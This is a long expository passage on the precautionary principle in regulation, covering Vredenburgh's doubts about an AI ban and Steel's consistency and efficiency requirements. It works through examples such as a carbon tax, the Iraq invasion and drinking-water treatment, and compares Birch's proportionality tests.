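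The total risk depends on whether the risks of the steps are independent. If the steps are either all dangerous or all harmless, because they depend on the same unknown fact about a class of chemicals, 50 steps may be no riskier than one, and the total stays at 0.2%. If no two steps could both cause the catastrophe, the total is 10%. Someone who knows only the risk of each step can conclude only that the total is between 0.2% and 10%.

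Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle must constrain a person's choices over time to be effective. This creates two further difficulties. One is that thresholds are usually vague. If "too risky" has no exact boundary, no single step takes the project across it. A principle meant to prevent procrastination can then encourage it, because there is always a case for taking one more step and being careful later.

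The other difficulty is that people ignore risks they have already survived. After 45 safe steps, the last five together carry a risk of just under 1%, which someone who looks only ahead will find acceptable. She could also have divided the project into ten batches of five at the start and approved each batch when its turn came. Every batch would have passed, and the total risk would still have been 9.5%. To keep to the threshold, she would have to count dangers that can no longer hurt anyone, which many people will find hard to justify.

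### Vredenburgh's doubts about an AI ban

Kate Vredenburgh's *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) applies Thoma's argument to AI. It replies to an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne about ways humanity might survive powerful AI, such as by agreeing to ban it. Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle would require a ban, or even permit one, although the principle seems a natural argument for a ban because the possible harm is extinction.

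Developing or deploying one slightly more advanced system adds very little to the probability of extinction, and its benefits in areas such as medicine or public services may be significant. The precautionary principle therefore permits each such decision when it is judged alone, but the decisions together may carry a risk that calls for caution. The principle does not specify which scope to use, and because the two give opposite answers, looking for an option acceptable under both cannot settle the matter. Vredenburgh expects culture and politics to determine the scope. She doubts that politicians will choose one that leads to a ban, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

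Some AI risks also accumulate without much warning. Vredenburgh borrows Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of a risk that grows as AI spreads through connected institutions and gradually weakens them. Her model is the financial system, where banks held less and less cash for decades. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so failures did not lead to stricter regulation until reserves were too low to absorb a shock. A knowledge condition that is met only after a serious accident would work badly against such a risk, because the accident may come only when the system is already fragile. Vredenburgh suggests testing the resilience of the whole system, as central banks now do with stress tests.

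Her claim that the principle might not *permit* a ban needs more support than the claim that it might not require one. If a single AI system falls below the threshold, the principle doesn't apply to it. It does not follow that someone must build the system. That conclusion requires another rule, such as cost-benefit analysis, or evidence that going without the system would cause serious harm.

### Judging whole policies instead of single acts

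An obvious answer to both Thoma and Vredenburgh is to apply the principle to policies. Steel discusses the choice between a local and a global frame using the example of antibiotics before surgery. A doctor can ask whether to prescribe them for one patient, or a hospital can ask whether to prescribe them for all such patients, and a decision rule may support opposite answers to the two questions. He notes that this problem affects all decision rules, and he thinks critics of the principle have the question about general practice in mind.

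Regulators mostly choose policies too. A policy of approving every step whose own risk is below 1% is a single choice, and in the example it leads to a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. That risk immediately triggers a version of the precautionary principle that applies to policies.

Vredenburgh could reply that the principle does not require a regulator to consider policies. But the proposed precaution gives the regulator a reason to choose one scope over another. If the precaution is a condition on one salmon farm's licence, the relevant risk is that farm's. If it is a law that covers every farm on the coast, the regulator is comparing the coast with the law to the coast without it, so the risks of all the farms count. A ban on powerful AI would cover the whole series of systems, so it would be a mistake to compare it with the risk of a single system. Vredenburgh's prediction about politicians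 may still be right, since they can make that mistake.

Judging a whole policy is harder when nobody knows how many decisions it will cover. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, describes a planner who approves farm chemicals with a rule that ignores risks below a threshold. Each chemical can pass on its own while the whole set fails, even if the chemicals do not interact. To be safe, she would have to assess together every chemical for which anyone will ever seek approval, which is impossible. Stefánsson notes that many other choice rules also give different answers for single acts and for series of acts.

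A planner who keeps a risk budget doesn't have to predict the future. She sets a limit of 1% on total risk and counts each approval against it, including past approvals that did no harm. At 0.2% per step, the budget covers five steps, for a total of 0.996%, and a sixth would exceed it. The budget also prevents the trick with the ten batches. But it depends on estimates of very small risks, which are often the least reliable, and it favours whoever applies first. Five trivial products could use up the budget before anyone seeks approval for a valuable medicine.

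A budget also requires someone with authority over the whole series. Suppose one country takes ten of the 50 steps and other countries take the remaining 40. If that country stops, the chance of catastrophe falls from 9.5% to 7.7%. Judging the series as a whole correctly identifies a danger far above the 1% threshold, but this country cannot reduce it below that threshold alone.

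## Checking that the rule does not forbid its own remedy

A regulator who uses Steel's tripod chooses a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. The precaution might do the same kind of damage as the activity it restricts, so she must also check it against Steel's consistency requirement. Munthe quotes Steel's book as saying that a precaution must not be "precluded by the same version of PP used to justify it", where PP stands for the precautionary principle.

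The words "same version" matter most. The regulator must judge the precaution by the harm condition and the knowledge condition that she used against the activity, without making either one stricter or looser. She can do this in four steps:

1. Write down the version: the harm, the evidence and the precaution.
2. List the harms that the precaution might plausibly cause.
3. Check whether any of them meets the harm condition, and whether the evidence for it meets the knowledge condition.
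4. If a harm meets both conditions, reject the precaution. If none does, keep it.

In the salmon example, Version A required tanks on land because escaped fish could plausibly destroy a wild stock. Tanks raise the company's costs and may eliminate some jobs, but neither effect destroys a wild stock, so neither counts against the tanks at this stage. But if the tanks drain into the river where wild salmon spawn, the waste water could plausibly smother the eggs and destroy the stock, so the precaution fails. Version A still forbids sea cages, but the regulator can require the company to clean the water or drain it elsewhere, and then test the new precaution.

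The idea of applying the principle to its own remedies predates Steel's book. The philosopher Marko Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, distinguishes three things critics might mean by calling the principle incoherent: its wording might contradict itself, following it might lead to contradictory instructions, or people might use it inconsistently. He finds no contradiction in the usual wordings and thinks inconsistent use is no reason to abandon a principle. That leaves the charge of contradictory instructions, which Gary Comstock, for example, made when he argued that the principle commits people both to developing genetically modified crops and to not developing them.

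Ahteensuu would add a clause requiring that it not be plausible that the precaution imposes an "unacceptable risk" on health or the environment. This is close to Steel's consistency requirement but looser, because an official could call a small risk from a pesticide unacceptable and a larger risk from banning it acceptable. Steel's requirement prevents this by applying the same conditions to the pesticide and the ban.

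### A carbon tax that passes

Steel's example of a precaution that passes is a tax on carbon emissions that rises gradually, so that power companies and households have time to change what they use. He relies on a version of the principle that Boyer-Kassem says he favours. Under this version, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if a scientifically plausible mechanism exists by which it can lead to a catastrophe. Burning fossil fuels meets both conditions. The mechanism is global warming, and Steel considers its potential effects catastrophic because "many millions of people could suffer severely harmful outcomes".

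The same rule then has to be applied to the tax. Steel cites an estimate that an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050, and he finds "little basis" for the idea that this would be an economic catastrophe. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, a 3.5% loss would delay reaching any given level of output by less than two years. The tax passes because the rule requires a scientifically plausible mechanism for catastrophe, and an imagined chain of events leading from the tax to economic collapse is not one.

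An immediate ban on fossil fuels would fail this check. Tractors and the lorries that carry food to cities need fuel, and much of the fertiliser farmers use is made with natural gas. The ban could plausibly cause famine, which is a catastrophe under the definition Steel applies to warming. The rule therefore supports the gradual tax and rejects the ban, even though the ban would reduce emissions faster.

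Manson objects that Steel never explains what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic catastrophe, or how to compare the two. This matters here because Steel measures the harm from warming in people and the harm from the tax in output. An average loss of 1% could include severe losses for some people. Ten million people are about an eighth of 1% of the world's population, so a tax could push that many into destitution with hardly any effect on world output. To apply the test fairly, a regulator should ask how many people the tax could severely harm, as Steel does for warming. If it could severely harm many millions, she could return the revenue to poor households and test the revised tax.

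Sunstein's link between regulatory cost and mortality makes the difficulty more concrete. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so a 1% loss is about $1 trillion. One of the more careful studies he cites estimates one death for every $15 million of cost. At that rate, a 1% loss would mean nearly 70,000 deaths a year and a 3.5% loss more than 230,000, adding up to millions over a few decades. But the study concerned American regulation, and there is no good reason to apply its figure to the whole world economy. A regulator can fairly reject such an extrapolation as evidence of catastrophe, but she must then also reject equally loose extrapolations about deaths from warming and base her case for the tax on better evidence.

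### Two precautions that fail

Boyer-Kassem notes that Steel also applies the principle to pre-emptive war. The contrasting case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American officials argued that Iraq might give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, and that waiting for proof was too dangerous. Their argument was precautionary because they described a catastrophe and how it could happen, then recommended a remedy before the evidence was complete.

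Even if the mechanism was plausible, an invasion could also lead to catastrophe by mechanisms at least as plausible. Bombing and street fighting kill civilians, and armed factions may fight a civil war if the state collapses. If Iraq did have such weapons, looters might have sold them to the terrorists the invasion was meant to stop. The version of the precautionary principle that supports the invasion therefore also forbids it.

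The invasion fails the test on the evidence available at the time of the decision, and it would have failed even if the war had turned out to be short. Inspectors later found no stockpiles, and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed, but the verdict doesn't depend on either fact. Failing the test doesn't mean that the threat was imaginary or that governments should have done nothing. Weapons inspections carried no comparable danger, and United Nations inspectors were working in Iraq until shortly before the invasion.

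Ahteensuu quotes another example from Sunstein. In 2002 the United States donated thousands of tons of corn to Zambia, whose government refused it because it probably contained some genetically modified kernels. Under what the World Health Organization called a conservative scenario, at least 35,000 Zambians would starve if the country could not find more corn. If the government refused the corn because it might endanger health, the refusal itself posed a much better documented danger to health. Any version of the precautionary principle whose harm condition covers tens of thousands of deaths would forbid the refusal.

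However, refusing the corn would have passed the test if the government had first secured other grain, because nobody would have starved as a result. If the government feared that farmers would plant the kernels, it could also have milled the corn before distributing it. In both Iraq and Zambia, one remedy fails the test, but the government remains free to look for another.

### What earlier replies left out

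One earlier reply to the charge that the principle defeats itself was to set a fixed threshold that excludes tiny risks. This would not have helped with Iraq, because there was some evidence for the dangers of both the war and the weapons. Steel's knowledge condition is also a threshold, but he adjusts it to each case.

In 2002 the bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent. Per Sandin replied that they had read it too literally. He argued that the principle forbids everything only if one ignores the context that real versions specify, which includes the kind of threat, the evidence and the action to take. In *Reply to Sandin* (2006), Holm answered that the version he and Harris had attacked already specified all of these. It applied only to serious harm to health or the environment that was irreversible and irremediable. It required measures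 that "effectively prevent the possibility of harm", such as a moratorium, even if the causal link was weak and the harm unlikely.

Holm also argued that some official texts are as sweeping as the critics suppose. His example is the 1992 Helsinki Convention on the Baltic Sea. Its parties must take preventive measures when there is reason to assume that substances or energy introduced into the sea may endanger health or marine life, damage amenities or even interfere with other legitimate uses of the sea. Sandin had cited the European Commission's view that practice was making the principle easier to apply. Holm replied that the Commission was hardly neutral, because it was defending the principle in trade disputes at the time.

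Holm's most interesting argument is that the precautionary principle would have stopped research on genetically modified plants at the start, before anyone could gather better evidence. Scientists had identified important risks just before researchers produced the first such plant, and at every later stage they could identify important risks in the next one. Restricting the principle to environmental damage would not have helped, because the risks were environmental. Requiring some reasonable scientific basis would not have helped either, since Holm thinks the early speculation was reasonable given how little anyone knew.

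This shows that the version is very restrictive, but not that it contradicts itself. "Do not produce the first plant" is a clear instruction. A contradiction arises only if the moratorium also triggers the rule, for instance because the missing crops might have prevented a famine. The moratorium probably does trigger a rule that accepts weak links and unlikely harms. Holm is therefore right about the version he and Harris attacked, but he goes too far in concluding that no context can make the principle coherent. A version that required stronger evidence, or recommended sealed greenhouses instead of a moratorium, could let the research continue without contradicting itself.

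Steel also rejects the appeal to context, because it hides the precaution's side effects. The consistency test requires the regulator to list them.

Some defenders of the precautionary principle appeal to the duty not to do harm. Steel replies that a regulation is itself an act, so this duty counts against it. Consistency avoids the problem because it requires comparing harms and evidence regardless of who acted.

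### Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead starts with cases where the rule can hardly defeat itself. He uses the maximin rule from the lake example, but only under four conditions. As Steel summarises them, nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to avert the catastrophe, it has only minor drawbacks, and any alternative might end in catastrophe. Gardiner calls this restricted rule the core of the precautionary principle and hopes to extend it to harder cases.

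Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, and a precaution that is certain to work would mean a loss of 1. Maximin recommends the precaution, because its worst case is −1 and the worst case without it is −1,000. Minimax regret also recommends it, because the result with the precaution is at most 1 worse than the best available, while the result without it can be 999 worse.

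If the precaution costs 600, maximin still recommends it, since −600 is better than −1,000. Minimax regret now recommends against it, because taking it unnecessarily wastes 600, while wrongly going without it makes the result only 400 worse. The easy case supports both rules equally, so it gives no reason to prefer either one in the hard case. Steel adds that critics such as Sunstein already accept cheap and certain precautions against catastrophe. They complain that real policies involve difficult trade-offs, which the core principle does not cover.

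The second of these objections depends on how we read the condition about cost. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner takes his conditions from John Rawls and requires only that decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum. This is a weaker condition than requiring the precaution to be cheap. A family may pay a large insurance premium and still care much more about not losing its house than about what else the money could buy. On this reading, the core principle might support an expensive climate policy, and Gardiner thinks the climate debate is about whether his conditions hold. The principle is therefore less trivial than Steel suggests. Steel's objection about hard cases remains, because the principle offers no guidance when people care a great deal about what they would give up.

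### Adjusting the conditions until a remedy passes

Steel's adjustable conditions can handle those cases, but an official who has already chosen a remedy might raise the knowledge condition until the evidence for the remedy's side effects no longer meets it. Simple algebra shows the limits of this method.

Rank the evidence for a harm as 1 if the harm is barely possible, 2 if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism and 3 if similar causes have already led to similar harm. Let *t* be the rank of the evidence that the activity leads to the harm, and let *s* be the rank of the strongest evidence that the precaution leads to the same kind of harm. If the knowledge condition is *k*, the version requires the precaution when *t* ≥ *k*, and the precaution passes the consistency test when *s* < *k*. Both hold only if:

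*s* < *k* ≤ *t*

A suitable knowledge condition therefore exists only when the evidence for the threat ranks higher than the evidence for the side effects. Otherwise, if the official raises *k* far enough to protect her remedy, that version of the principle no longer applies to the threat. The table uses rough ranks for the examples above.

| Threat and precaution | *t* | *s* | Values of *k* that work |
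|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, gradual carbon tax | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Climate change, immediate ban on fossil fuels | 2 | 2 | None |
| Iraqi weapons, invasion | 2 | 3 | None |
| Modified corn, refusal without other grain | 1 | 3 | None |

People can dispute these ranks, but they would be disputing the evidence, which is what regulators should be discussing. The carbon tax also shows why the knowledge condition must not be too low. At *k* = 1, the mere possibility of the tax leading to collapse would be enough to forbid it, as in Manson's argument from the many gods.

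If several values of *k* work, Steel's procedure selects the least demanding one, so a given harm and precaution lead to only one knowledge condition. Boyer-Kassem reports that Steel's appendix formalises the tripod and includes "an important uniqueness theorem about suitable versions of PP". The argument here is much simpler than a formal theorem, but it shows that uniqueness is valuable because an official with only one permissible standard of evidence can't choose the one that suits her. It also assumes that one can rank all the evidence by strength. Scientists may know how one chemical could cause cancer without having seen any cases, and may have seen cases near a factory using another chemical without knowing the mechanism. If they can't agree which evidence is stronger, there may be more than one defensible standard.

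The official has more freedom with the harm condition. For Iraq, she could define a catastrophe as a million deaths in a single attack. No one expected the invasion to kill that many people at once, so *s* falls to 1 and the invasion passes at *k* = 2. It passes because her definition excludes deaths spread over years of fighting. The definition should instead cover a given number of deaths from any cause over any length of time. Even then, she could set the number above the expected deaths from the war.

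A harm condition can also be too narrow by accident. The Helsinki Convention covers substances and energy that enter the sea. Suppose a government stops a factory from discharging waste into the Baltic, and the factory burns the waste beside a town instead. The smoke may make more people ill than the discharge did, but the Convention's rule might not apply to it because it goes into the air. The precaution would then pass the consistency test even if it did more harm than the discharge. Steel found the same fault in Sandin's appeal to context, and requiring consistency can't correct it when the harm condition leaves out the harm. The practical solution is to define the harm by its effect, such as lung disease in a certain number of people, rather than by where the pollution goes.

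Munthe adds that one can set the harm and knowledge conditions in innumerable ways that yield precautions passing the consistency test, and that these choices can lead to very different policies. Consistency therefore does not determine which policy is right. This supports his view that Steel's theory needs an ethics, since someone has to choose the safety target.

### Rules that ban everything

Munthe also objects that a failed test counts against the precaution, not the version of the principle, because consistency is a property of a precaution under a given version. For example, the rule that Sunstein attacks forbids any option with a plausible risk. Every precaution against arsenic carries some plausible risk, so they all fail under that rule. The test shows that the rule can't justify any of those precautions, but it doesn't refute the rule, which still forbids everything.

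Steel claims that his requirement would "eliminate versions of PP that ban everything". Munthe disagrees. He argues that failing this requirement would show at most that such a version has no practical use, and that a norm can be valid without having any use. His example is "do not needlessly torture unicorns!", a valid rule that nobody will ever have occasion to follow.

Munthe prefers a separate requirement for the rules themselves: a plausible version of the principle must not *systematically* ban all options. In his book, Steel treats this requirement as a misunderstanding of consistency. Munthe replies that he never meant it as an account of consistency, and that the two requirements could work together, with his used to choose rules and Steel's used to choose precautions.

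Munthe is right about the definition, but Steel's procedure for choosing a version of the principle answers his objection. As the encyclopedia describes it, the procedure requires a *consistently applicable* version. A version under which every precaution fails doesn't qualify, so the regulator would try a stricter knowledge condition. The procedure therefore eliminates rules that ban everything, even though the consistency requirement alone does not.

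The word "systematically" is still useful because how often a rule bans every option helps show whether the rule itself is at fault. Suppose a regulator applies a proposed rule to a hundred past decisions. If it bans every option in three of them, those cases may just have been very hard, and she could keep the rule for the others, but if it does so in ninety, the rule is at fault. Steel's procedure works on one case at a time, so she could follow it and adjust the same bad rule ninety times with no instruction to discard it.

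### When no precaution passes

In hard cases, a reasonable rule may reject every precaution being considered. Ahteensuu notes that a conflict may arise only when people have to choose between two unacceptable risks. Steel calls a situation in which every option risks catastrophe a *dismal scenario*.

Suppose a fungus is spreading towards a country's main food crop, and the only effective fungicide could poison rivers that millions of people drink from. Both catastrophes have a plausible mechanism. Under a version of the precautionary principle that requires only a plausible mechanism, the government must act against the fungus but may not spray.

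Steel suggests raising the knowledge condition, since the evidence for the two dangers may differ. If the fungus has already destroyed the crop in neighbouring countries, while the evidence of danger to the rivers comes from laboratory work, then *t* = 3 and *s* = 2, so spraying passes at *k* = 3. If instead the fungicide has already poisoned people elsewhere and the spread of the fungus is only a projection, no knowledge condition will justify spraying.

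The government can also change the precaution. It could spray only fields far from the rivers and import grain to replace the rest of the harvest. Either measure might be inadequate alone, but together they might prevent famine without plausibly threatening the water. Changing the precaution is often more promising than adjusting the evidence, because the first list of precautions is seldom complete.

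If the evidence for both dangers is equally strong and no better precaution exists, this version cannot justify spraying. That does not justify doing nothing, because leaving the fungus alone risks the famine that triggered the rule. An official who waits because spraying failed the test has not applied the same test to waiting.

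## Fitting the remedy to the threat at the least cost

When several precautions pass the consistency test, Steel's efficiency requirement favours the least costly. Munthe reads the requirement as a reply to critics who think the precautionary principle leads to unacceptable extra risks or opportunity costs, the benefits people give up by spending money on a precaution instead of something else.

Side effects that are irrelevant to the consistency test also matter for efficiency. The expense and job losses from moving modified salmon into tanks did not count against the tanks under that test, but they do count when the regulator compares the tanks with another precaution that protects the stock equally well.

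### Three remedies for a city's water

Suppose a city of a million people disinfects its drinking water. The disinfectant reacts with rotting leaves in the reservoir to form a by-product that could plausibly damage kidneys. On the highest estimate toxicologists find credible, the by-product makes 1,000 people seriously ill each year, and that number would fall in proportion to exposure.

The regulator's safety target is at most 500 serious illnesses a year from the water supply. If a scientifically plausible mechanism could cause illnesses to exceed that target, her version of the principle requires a precaution that brings them back within it. She considers three remedies.

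| Remedy | Yearly cost | Illnesses left from the by-product | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop disinfecting the water | Saves $2 million | 0 | Fails consistency, because infections could make thousands seriously ill |
| Send out leaflets recommending household filters | $500,000 | 950 | Too weak to be the precaution the version recommends |
| Install carbon filters at the waterworks | $8 million | 200 | Passes |

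The table shows why efficiency has to come after consistency. If the regulator first picked the cheapest remedy that removes the by-product, she would stop disinfecting. Her choice would then fail the consistency test, leaving her with no precaution even though the carbon filters were available. She avoids this by ranking only the remedies that pass the test.

The leaflets pass the consistency test, since they make nobody ill. They fail only because this version of the principle specifies what the precaution must achieve. The Wingspread Statement requires only "precautionary measures", so under that wording the efficient choice would be leaflets rather than filters, and leaflets for one street rather than for the whole city. A regulator who wants to use the efficiency requirement must therefore specify how much protection she wants before she looks at prices.

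She also has to decide what to include in the price. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke, who interpret the precautionary principle through minimax regret, favour "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if the feared harm isn't real. If the carbon filters also removed pesticide residues that the city now spends $3 million a year treating, their net cost would be $5 million. Leaving out such savings makes precaution look too expensive, which is the bias Steel found in studies of regulation's unintended effects.

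### What a higher price should buy

A fourth remedy, fine membranes, would leave only 20 illnesses a year from the by-product, at a cost of $20 million. The membranes pass the consistency test and easily meet the target, but the efficiency requirement still favours the carbon filters, which cost less.

That may be the right choice. The membranes would prevent 180 more illnesses than the filters for an extra $12 million, or about $67,000 per illness, and the city might prevent more illness by spending that money on clinics. But if the membranes cost $9 million, preventing the same 180 illnesses would cost about $5,600 each, which many people would consider a bargain to avoid kidney damage. Read literally, the efficiency requirement would still select the filters, because it compares only the costs of the remedies that pass.

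The opposite problem arises when a remedy falls just short of the target. If a smaller set of filters cost $1 million and left 550 illnesses, it would prevent 450 illnesses for about $2,200 each. Because it misses the target by 50, the regulator must spend another $7 million on the full set, which prevents 350 more at $20,000 each. The extra spending could be worthwhile too, but meeting the efficiency requirement doesn't show that it is.

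A regulator could respond by changing the target. With a limit of 100 illnesses, the carbon filters would be too weak, and she would choose the membranes at either price. But the least-cost rule applies only once a target is set. To choose sensibly between 100 and 500, she has to consider what each target would cost and what the extra protection is worth.

### Comparing costs without endless delay

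Cost estimates can be as uncertain as estimates of harm. Suppose engineers expect the carbon filters to cost between $6 million and $12 million a year, and a new ultraviolet system that protects people equally well to cost between $4 million and $14 million. Nobody can show which is cheaper, so if the regulator has to prove that a remedy is the cheapest before ordering it, the city will install neither.

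Steel's meta-precautionary principle, which excludes decision rules that allow uncertainty to block a decision, also applies to this comparison. He says officials should not let scientific uncertainty become "grounds for continual delay" when they compare the efficiency of policies. The regulator could therefore choose using her best estimates, or run a trial with a fixed end date and install the carbon filters if the results are inconclusive.

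The filters would prevent up to 800 illnesses a year, so a two-year trial without them could mean 1,600 more illnesses. The city could reduce that number by installing filters in part of the system during the trial. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, points out that decision-makers can always delay a decision to improve their information. He thinks Steel treats how long to wait mainly as a question about knowledge, although any answer also affects the burdens people bear in morally relevant ways. In the city, some people would fall ill during the trial to provide information that lowers other people's water bills.

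Crabs and lobsters are a real example of delay, although here the excuse was weak evidence. Birch (2017) recounts in *Refining the precautionary framework* that a European scientific panel recommended in 2005 that animal welfare law protect decapods, the group that includes both animals. Legislators did not adopt the recommendation, and researchers later questioned some of the experiments behind it. Better evidence that decapods feel pain then appeared, but by 2017 neither the European Union nor Britain had responded to it. Birch argued that a government with tentative evidence should either protect the animals at once or make further research a funding priority and commit to an early review. Either course would have satisfied Steel's requirement, because neither lets officials wait indefinitely for evidence that nobody is collecting.

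### Proportionality in European policy

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives guidelines for using the principle across the European Union. It says measures should be "proportional to the chosen level of protection". A measure must achieve that level but must not aim at zero risk, which the Commission says rarely exists. A total ban may therefore be excessive, though in some cases it may be the only possible response.

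The Commission also asks officials to consider less restrictive alternatives that would give an *equivalent* level of protection, such as tighter controls, provisional limits or safer substitutes. This is a more careful test than choosing the least costly measure. The ultraviolet system and the carbon filters protect people equally well, so an official can choose the less burdensome of the two. The membranes protect people better than either, so an official cannot exclude them on the basis of this guideline alone.

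The Commission asks officials to compare remedies that offer different amounts of protection by examining the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, in the short and long term. Officials should use an economic cost-benefit analysis where feasible, but also consider how well each option works and whether the public accepts it. The Commission says that public health should have more weight than economic considerations but doesn't say how much more, so two officials could follow the guideline and still disagree about paying $67,000 to prevent one illness.

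The Commission treats that disagreement as political, calling the judgment of what risk is acceptable to society "an eminently political responsibility". In the city, toxicologists can estimate how many people each remedy would leave ill, but elected officials would have to choose the target of 500. This division of work is sensible, though it doesn't help the officials choose.

One of the Commission's guidelines requires officials to include long-term harms when they judge whether rapid action is proportionate. Some effects appear ten or twenty years after exposure, when the exposure can no longer be undone. If the city's by-product damaged kidneys only after 15 years, a comparison limited to the next five would show the filters preventing no illness.

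### Resnik's reasonable measures

David Resnik, a philosopher and bioethicist, builds cost into a broader standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version of the principle requires "reasonable measures" against threats that are plausible and serious. A threat's seriousness depends on how much harm it could do and whether the damage is reversible. Its plausibility depends on scientific considerations, such as whether the hypothesis fits what is already known and whether similar causes have had similar effects.

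Resnik suggests that a reasonable measure should be effective, proportional to the threat, realistic about it, cost-effective and consistently applied. He considers none of these criteria strictly necessary and does not think the list is complete. A regulator could therefore trade one criterion against another. If the membranes cost $9 million, she could reasonably prefer them to the carbon filters, because she can judge cost-effectiveness by considering what the extra million buys.

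The same flexibility makes Resnik's standard harder to enforce. An official who wants to send leaflets can call them realistic and cheap, and a critic can reply that they are ineffective, but the standard doesn't specify which criterion takes priority. Steel's requirement would exclude the leaflets once the regulator had set her target. His approach leaves less room for judgement, but it protects better against an official who has already made up her mind.

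### Birch's four tests

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes a procedure for a citizens' panel to judge whether measures are proportionate. The book is about beings that might be able to suffer, such as unresponsive patients and crabs, but Birch also uses the procedure to discuss pesticides and the COVID-19 pandemic. About 150 randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts and then apply four tests to each proposed measure.

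1. *Permissibility in principle:* could the measure be ethically acceptable in the right circumstances?
2. *Adequacy:* does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if no permissible measure can, reduce it as far as any permissible measure would?
3. *Reasonable necessity:* does it avoid harms and costs beyond those reasonably necessary to be adequate?
4. *Consistency:* can people reconcile it with how they treat other risks, including any new risk that the measure creates?

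The permissibility test can exclude measures that Steel's two requirements would not. Suppose the city could protect its residents' kidneys by secretly adding an experimental drug to the water for $3 million a year. If the drug had no dangerous side effects, it would pass Steel's consistency test and cost less than the carbon filters. Birch's panel would reject it immediately, because international law gives people an absolute right not to undergo medical experiments without their consent. Steel could count the violation as a cost, but he would then need to put a price on it. Governments may limit many other rights for a legitimate purpose, as they did during pandemic lockdowns, and Birch leaves such measures for the later tests.

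To judge whether a measure is adequate, the panel decides what level of risk is acceptable. Experts estimate how far each measure would reduce the risk and state their confidence in the estimate. Birch refuses to set a universal threshold, such as a 10% chance of harm, because it would be arbitrary and insensitive to the details of each case. He also refuses to leave the decision to ethicists, because that would put their values above everyone else's.

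Birch's fallback for cases where no measure reaches an acceptable level could be very expensive, because it requires the best protection available. If the panel would accept only 10 illnesses a year, the membranes would be inadequate, since they leave 20. If a new reservoir costing $500 million a year would leave 15, the panel would have to recommend it over the membranes, at nearly $100 million for each further illness prevented. The reasonable necessity test could not exclude the reservoir, because that test only limits costs beyond what adequacy requires. The panel could avoid this result by reconsidering what it finds acceptable, and Birch does ask panels to bear in mind that ordinary life involves tolerating some risks. But cost would then influence the adequacy test.

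Birch illustrates reasonable necessity with the European Union's 2018 ban on three neonicotinoid pesticides, after evidence linked them to the collapse of bee colonies. Regulators could have banned all neonicotinoids or even all synthetic pesticides, but they considered this excessive for the threat they had identified. Birch takes no position on whether the narrower ban was enough.

Birch's panel applies this test before it checks consistency, the reverse of Steel's order. This order doesn't lead the city to stop disinfecting its water just because that is the cheapest way to remove the by-product. Reasonable necessity covers harms as well as money, so the resulting infections count against the proposal when the panel applies the test.

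The result of a search for the least burdensome measure also depends on who lists the options. Birch notes that experts wrote the short list of policies for Climate Assembly UK, a national citizens' panel. As far as he can tell, they left out radical options such as the Green Party's plan, which included a carbon tax of £500 per tonne. He proposes publishing the list well before the panel meets and letting affected groups add any feasible option. The water regulator could do the same, since the membranes would have been the cheapest remedy to pass if nobody had mentioned carbon filters.

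### Different meanings of consistency

Birch praises Steel for emphasising consistency but uses the word more broadly. The European Commission uses it in a third sense, asking that measures be comparable "in nature and scope" with those already taken in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete.

| Meaning | What the regulator compares | Example from the city |
|---|---|---|
| Steel's consistency requirement | The precaution's own dangers with the conditions that triggered the rule | Stopping disinfection fails because infections could exceed the same limit |
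| Consistency with precedent (European Commission) | The precaution with earlier measures against similar risks | If the city spends $10 per resident on filtering out a well-understood poison, $8 for a similar threat is in line |
| Consistency within a package (Birch) | Measures adopted at the same time | The city should not install filters while ordering the waterworks to use more disinfectant than necessary |

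A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a country bans imported cheese because of a plausible risk of infection but allows domestic cheese that carries the same risk. The ban won't necessarily make anyone ill, so it may well pass Steel's test. But it treats like cases differently, which the Commission's guidelines on consistency and non-discrimination are meant to prevent. One of the Commission's stated aims is to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism.

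Birch doubts that consistency with precedent should be a basic requirement, because it favours existing policy even when the evidence is changing quickly. If a city has underprotected its residents for decades, matching its earlier measures continues the mistake. He would allow a panel to break with precedent if it can justify doing so.

His example of an inconsistent package comes from the pandemic. In summer 2020 the British government encouraged people to return to indoor restaurants through a scheme called Eat Out to Help Out, while it was preparing for a second wave of infections. Either policy alone might have passed Steel's test. Birch also has a requirement close to Steel's, that a precaution should not create a new threat serious enough to justify undoing it. But he doesn't say that the panel must judge both threats by the same harm and evidence conditions, so Steel's version leaves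 less room for favouring one side.

### Klein's doubt about fine distinctions in law

A regulator may know the right precaution for each case but be unable to write it into law. Klein raises this worry about Birch's earlier proposal to extend the precautionary principle to animals. He finds the extension plausible but expects laws based on a norm about norms to "lack the fineness of grain that we would hope to achieve".

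Birch's proposal shows how such coarseness can arise. Under it, the law can protect a whole order of animals once one statistically significant experiment shows one credible sign of sentience in that order. Birch excludes anecdotes, even from reliable observers, because political opponents would question the observers' motives. A simple public standard is harder to block, but it can't distinguish finely between strong and weak evidence. In response to other commentators, he amended the proposal so that a single sign may sometimes lead to urgent research instead of immediate protection. That gives legislators a milder option, but they still have only a few levels of response.

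Klein suggests filling the gap with a parallel from the ethics of studying looted artefacts, where people also face choices that a general law may not settle. An archaeologist who may legally study a looted tablet still has to consider whether publishing her findings would raise its market value and encourage more looting. A scientist whose experiments on an animal are legal could likewise ask whether she needs to do them.

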